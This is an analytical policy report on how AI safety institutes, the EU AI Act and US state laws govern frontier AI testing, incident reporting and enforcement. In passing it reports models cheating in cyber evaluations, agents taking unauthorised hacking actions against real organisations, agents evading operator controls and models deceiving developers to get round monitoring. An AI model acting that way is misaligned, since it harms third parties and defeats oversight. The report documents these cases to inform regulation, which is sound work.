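### From test results to standards

An institute that runs evaluations learns which details a measurement standard has to specify. For example, AISI has found that an AI agent's apparent capability depends on how much computation it may use during a test. If a rule only required developers to test their models for hacking ability, a developer could comply, stop each test early and report a reassuring score. A useful standard would have to set a minimum amount of computation, or at least make developers disclose how much they allowed.

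In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can't detect this from a score alone, so they have to read the record of what the model did. AISI has released free software to help them do so, and its general testing platform, Inspect, has been open to anyone since 2024. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Shared software can make results comparable well before any formal standard exists, because two groups running the same test in the same way can check each other's work.

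Fort notes that people often agree on the need for standards without saying what they mean by the word. Fort expects three benefits from standards: comparability, clear guidance for industry, and a way to turn the general language of regulation into something a developer can follow. An institute's experience helps most with comparability. It helps less with deciding how much risk is acceptable, since testing can't settle that.

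The next step is for an institute to write down what it has learned. In October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. The prime minister had promised the United Nations in September to work towards standards for secure and transparent development. The paper argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

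The American centre, CAISI, published more detailed guidance the same month, within weeks of OpenAI's pause. CAISI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, and another is to notify the government.

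The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that undermine its operator's controls, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. This definition may prove more important than the advice, because without a shared definition a company can decide that an embarrassing event was a bug and leave it out of its reports.

All ten practices are voluntary. A legislature could turn "notify government" into a duty with a deadline and a fine, but CAISI can only recommend it. The international network of institutes finished its first guide to good evaluation in July 2026, which is also voluntary.

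### Why let an institute lead?

The best argument for institutes is that they can know things companies don't. A developer can measure whether its model gives accurate answers about a pathogen, but it may not know at which step people who tried to use one as a weapon have failed. Intelligence agencies might have that information. AISI has argued since 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to build such information into their tests. The NCSC's work on Zero Energy and the National Security Agency's on the American guidance suggest that this advantage exists in practice. Private auditors could receive some of the same secrets, but governments would have to vet them first.

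Institutes can also compare companies. Developers rarely show rivals their unreleased models, but AISI has tested models from several developers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents this work as a shared evidence base that can counter hype and misinformation. Without it, ministers and MPs judging a company's claims would have to rely on that company, its competitors or campaigners.

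An institute without legal powers can also act quickly. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and didn't need a new law to add hacking agents to its work. But its tests also become obsolete quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, which models solved the first time it was used, and it will now have to build a harder one. Replacing the range would take longer if a legislature had written it into a statute.

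Developers also benefit, which helps explain why they cooperate. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. A company can then fix these flaws before criminals find them, and it gains some credibility by letting the government examine its models.

### The trouble with needing permission

A company can refuse to give an institute access, or promise it and be slow to provide it, as happened after the Bletchley summit. Access has improved a great deal since then, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's access has been under threat.

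Developers are also most likely to refuse testing when refusal does the most damage. A developer that expects a bad result, or is hurrying to beat a competitor, has a reason to delay testing until after release, while one that expects a good result loses little by allowing it. So even an institute that tests nine models out of ten may well miss the one it most needed to test.

The problem is smaller for models with openly published weights, which anyone can download and test. AISI found in July 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use such findings to prepare, but if AISI first sees an open model on the day of its release, it's too late to recommend keeping the weights private.

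Critics also worry that an institute will go easy on the companies whose models it needs. There is some evidence against this. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still gave AISI the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later, so in this case an unflattering report didn't end cooperation. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI softened or withheld anything else to protect the relationship.

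Pressure can also come from an institute's own government, and CAISI is the clearer warning. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. It may still do good work in private, but the case for trusting a public tester depends heavily on other people being able to read its findings, and on the tester being free to displease the government as well as the companies.

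Institutes need some supervision too. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) frankly describes these changes, which the NCSC supported. But AISI chose its own remedy and decided when it was ready to restart, much as OpenAI did.

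Testing before release misses some risks even when companies cooperate fully. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, but much of the risk depends on how a developer uses a model inside the company. The paper recommends giving independent assessors access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether the models behave as intended. These assessments should run continuously, it recommends, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising alarms. Chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. AISI researchers have begun similar work by attacking some companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses. Hosting assessors requires far more of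 a company than lending out a model for four days, and the company can withdraw access at any time.

### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Supporters of voluntary access reply that legal powers could leave an institute knowing less. At present, a developer's engineers can share an unfinished model, or a problem they don't yet understand, without much fear of consequences. If the institute could punish the company, or pass what it learned to someone who could, the same material might become proof of a violation. Lawyers would then check every message, and the company would supply only what the law required. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

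This argument is partly right, because companies have voluntarily given AISI things that a legislature might not have thought to demand, such as models without their safeguards and a chance to attack their internal monitors. But a legal power wouldn't necessarily end this cooperation, since companies would still want to learn about their flaws and stay on good terms with the government.

At least one large developer wants governments to have legal power over testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release and "make that testing mandatory under the rule of law". Microsoft already has voluntary agreements with both institutes, so it knows what cooperation involves and evidently doesn't expect a legal requirement to ruin it. The proposal also serves Microsoft's interests, since a mandatory test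 would bind its competitors too, and the company wants governments to build on practices that the industry has already developed. Still, its position counts against the claim that developers would respond to a law by refusing to cooperate.

Aviation offers some evidence that people will be candid about safety problems with a body that can't punish them, even when a separate regulator can. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers, while the Federal Aviation Administration has kept its power to penalise them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. NASA has received well over a million reports. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI, which has so few developers that removing a company's name from a report would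 rarely conceal its identity.

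## How does the European Union make safety rules binding?

The European Union has given a public body the legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to take the model off the European market, and impose fines.

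Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Nearly every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, have further safety duties. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

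### Which models carry the extra duties?

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the models' wide reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Officials would struggle to classify models with that definition alone, so the Act adds a threshold for training compute. According to the law firm Steptoe, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023.

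A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

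A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office can find out about a model while it is still in training. AISI gets that kind of warning only if a company chooses to give it.

Developers can contest the presumption by arguing that their model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops, without reopening the whole Act. It may need to, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

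### What Article 55 requires

The extra duties are in Article 55, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. A developer must:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
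- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Words like "adequately" won't go out of date, but they can be interpreted in many ways. A developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether Article 55 required another month of testing for a model. On its own, the article is barely specific enough to count as a safety standard.

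It's also unclear how far the duties apply before a model is released. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to agents that hacked outside organisations. That may depend on whether the model was already on the market.

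The Act's narrow definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent evaded its operator's controls but caused none of these harms, that could count as a control incident under the American guidance but not as a serious incident under the Act.

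### From a legal duty to a procedure

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, provides much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies mainly to developers of systemic-risk models.

Suppose again that a developer worries its next model could help a novice make a pathogen. If it had signed the Code, it would go through roughly these steps, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025):

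1. It writes a safety framework, finishing no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission and two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets trigger points, such as an amount of training computation, at which the developer will run quick tests.
2. Before release it carries out a full assessment. It writes scenarios in which a novice uses the model, tests how much the model would help, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
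3. It compares the results with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed an ability and users may find ways round its safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report before release, explaining the risks it found, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose.
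6. After release it keeps monitoring the model and gives independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith.

The Code also requires independent evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search fails to find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

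A signatory must report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The five-day rule partly makes up for the Act's narrow definition of a serious incident, because it covers breaches that might not have injured anyone yet.

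This is a detailed process standard, and it requires the reasoning about thresholds and severity that Ziosi and colleagues often found missing from companies' own frameworks. But each developer still proposes its own tiers, so the EU hasn't set a common limit on how much help a model may give our novice. Each developer must choose a limit and justify it to a regulator.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to mitigate risk but doesn't specify who inside a company should be responsible for it. The Code requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving independent assurance that the system works. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* added a legal analysis of this requirement and a checklist, drawing on other safety-critical industries.

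### Who signed, and what difference does it make?

Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil-society groups. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove that it meets the transparency and copyright rules another way. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list. Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

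Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply either way. Signing changes how a developer proves that it has met them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The office has also promised to treat early shortfalls as good-faith delays, since some measures, such as the security requirements, take time to put in place. Signatories can withdraw at any time but would then lose these benefits.

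A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore sets a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Meta could comply with the law using different methods, but it would probably have to explain how they differ from the Code's.

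Signing the Code doesn't make a company immune from enforcement, because the AI Office could find that the company had followed it badly or overlooked a risk. Under the Act, a developer is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

### The enforcement ladder

The AI Office can increase pressure on a developer in steps. The table lists each step and whether the Office had publicly used it by December 5, 2026.

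| Step | What the AI Office can do | Public use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss a developer's practices informally | Since August 2025 |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | First sent August 24, 2026 |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do it | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or better safeguards | None announced |
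| Market restriction (Article 93) | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes dialogue as the "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Like government institutes, EU officials try to learn through cooperation, but they can still pursue the matter if a company stops cooperating.

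If documents don't settle a question, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It may request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would also cover the weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. This access would let officials examine a model much more closely than a customer can.

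A dispute can end without a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that a developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make legally binding. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Once a promise is binding, a company will find it much harder to abandon. For example, if Anthropic's old promise to pause had been binding in this way, the company couldn't have dropped it just by publishing a new policy.

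A developer that ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out required measures faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

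The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

### What has the AI Office done with its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, who represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

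Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they protected their models, online and physically, from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. These are sensible questions, and protecting model weights had been one of the companies' weakest points under the White House commitments.

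Not every developer received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. Fewer were probably asked about safety, since Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright requests. Some of the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

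The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen said in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both later received further questions about their safety incidents. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and continued silence can then lead to a fine.

By December 5, 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, corrective measures or fines under these rules. The AI Office may have achieved something in private talks, but there is no public evidence yet that its powers have changed how a developer builds or releases a model.

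Four months is a short time for a European regulator. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, whose main duties began for the biggest companies in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. If the AI Office took as long, its first fine would come in late 2028. By then the model at fault would be several generations out of date, so a fine would do more to deter the next developer than to address the original danger. Binding commitments or a market restriction could come sooner, but the AI Office hasn't yet tried either.

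### What did the AI Omnibus change?

In July 2026, the EU postponed one part of its AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, though many people believed it had postponed the whole act. High-risk systems are uses of AI in sensitive settings such as employment and education. The Parliament and member states delayed these rules by adopting an amending law called the AI Omnibus. Most of the rules had been due in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, they start on August 2, 2028.

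The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the original date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

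The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which together made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The rules for frontier models depended on neither, because the Code of Practice supplied the technical detail in place of a formal standard and the Commission enforces the rules itself. If lawmakers had left the detail of Article 55 to the standards bodies alone, they might have had to postpone that article as well.

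### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The most common worry about the AI Office is that it is too small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even AISI, which has far more testing experience, spent months building Zero Energy, which covers only one kind of danger.

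The unit's 36 staff can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the AI Office can appoint outsiders to carry out evaluations. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. The Act makes developers do most of the testing, so the Office mainly has to review it. Central enforcement also avoids a problem with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which 27 countries enforce at different speeds and with different resources. But the panel only advises and can't replace full-time staff, and people able to test a frontier model are scarce everywhere. A unit of this size can probably read every Model Report carefully but would struggle to evaluate several leading models at once, especially since the Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise.

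Staffing also affects how much the fines deter violations. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. The expected penalty is at most €30 million if the AI Office would catch one violation in ten, and at most €150 million if it would catch half. Releasing a model a few months early could easily be worth more than €30 million to such a company. These sums leave out the loss of European customers if the AI Office restricted a model, which could cost a large developer more than the fine.

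A related criticism is that the AI Office relies on what developers declare. Developers calculate their own training computation, choose their tests and report the results. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made this point in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The three organisations asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims and to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

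The Commission can reply that a false declaration now carries a penalty, which it did not under the White House or Seoul pledges. The AI Office can also learn of violations from employees, who have a secure whistleblower tool, and from companies that build products on a model, which have a separate channel for complaints about its developer. These measures make lying riskier but do less to address honest mistakes. If a developer runs a weak test, believes the reassuring result and reports it accurately, a whistleblower would have nothing to disclose. Someone would have to repeat the test to find that kind of error, and the AI Office has not yet announced that it has repeated one.

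### Did the companies write their own rules?

The companies had considerable influence over the Code. They commented on each draft, and model developers had their own workshops with its drafters. The March 2025 draft contained 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final version has ten. Some of the reduction was reorganization. Whistleblower protection, for instance, had its own commitment and is now part of another. But independent outside assessment also lost its separate commitment, and it now comes with the exceptions described earlier.

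There were good reasons to involve developers, who know which tests are possible and what safeguards cost. Rules they couldn't follow would not have protected anyone. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it isn't simply what the industry wanted. The independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the AI Board could have rejected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence practice elsewhere as a minimum standard.

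A bigger concern is that a new version of the Code doesn't automatically bind existing signatories. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and it chairs a Signatory Taskforce that already discusses how to apply it. But if the Code changes, the Office has to invite signatories to sign again, and it may be tempted to keep the update mild so that they do. A company that refused would still have its duties under Article 55 and would have to prove by other means that it met them. How strongly this encourages companies to sign depends on whether the Office shows that it can make things harder for those that haven't.

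## What do US state laws on frontier AI require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine. No state has given anyone the job of telling a developer that its framework isn't good enough, which the EU's AI Office can do. Only California's law, SB 53, is fully in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two start a year later.

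### Which developers does SB 53 cover?

California's SB 53 applies to broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places a few basic duties on anyone who trains such a model. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

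ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* notes that only the largest training runs reach that figure, so a large company would not have to report on a very capable model that it trained with less compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

The statute covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information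 that people could easily find elsewhere, which matches Anderljung and colleagues' view that evaluators should judge what a model adds.

### What does a large developer have to publish?

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The statute doesn't dictate these choices. For example, a developer worried that its model could help a novice make a pathogen must describe its threshold, but it can decide how much help is too much.

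The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A weaker rule could therefore apply for several weeks before the public hears of it.

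SB 53 also covers models a company uses internally, which the EU's AI Act less certainly covers. The company's framework must address the risk that such a model evades oversight. The company must also send a summary of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

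A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
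- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This list is narrow enough that a thief could copy the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have five days to report a serious breach of that kind.

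California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. Companies can't retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Other employees who notice the same danger have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

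Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour, and its maximum fine under the EU's rules would be about $300 million. SB 53 also gives no official the power to stop a release.

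### What did California give up after SB 1047?

California had tried something much stricter a year earlier. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have:

- banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties;
- required developers to be able to shut a model down fully before they began training it;
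- required an outside audit every year;
- given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident;
- set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, where the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

For a model that cost $200 million in computation, those fines would have reached $20 million and $60 million. Losing the ban on unreasonable releases mattered more, because under SB 1047 a court could have considered whether a developer had taken enough care, whatever the developer had promised in its safety plan. Under SB 53, a court mainly has to decide whether the developer did what it had promised and told the truth about it.

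After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their June 2025 report. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch, which helped it pass. The state senate had approved an earlier version by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Newsom signed the final text exactly a year after his veto. He had objected that SB 1047 looked only at the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's heavy duties but kept the compute threshold, the feature he had criticised.

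### How do New York and Illinois differ?

New York also weakened its law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) still lists the $10 million figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's and cut the fines. The final version also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE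 Act)*.

The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe that one has happened. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and the office can write rules, including new reporting requirements. California has no comparable specialist regulator.

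Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, that the state House passed it unanimously and that only five senators voted against it.

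| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework and release reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
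| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

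The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sensible rules on who can be an auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must describe any material failure to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may know much more than the officials who would have to act on the findings.

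State laws can have national effects, because a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes have in effect set a national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws' national effect depends on Congress and the courts letting them stand.

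### How has California enforced SB 53?

As of December 5, 2026, no penalties under SB 53 were publicly known. The public also can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals annually from 2027.

Outsiders have alleged several violations. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first complaint in February, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour in models with high cyber risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk but apparently released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

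A second dispute began in September, and the evidence against OpenAI looks stronger. In May the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, committing to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

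In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in the most serious incident of the year. OpenAI disclosed the attack, although SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. The likely reason is that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or some catastrophic harm, and the fourth, which covers deceptive models, requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

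In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but the law does have a gap.

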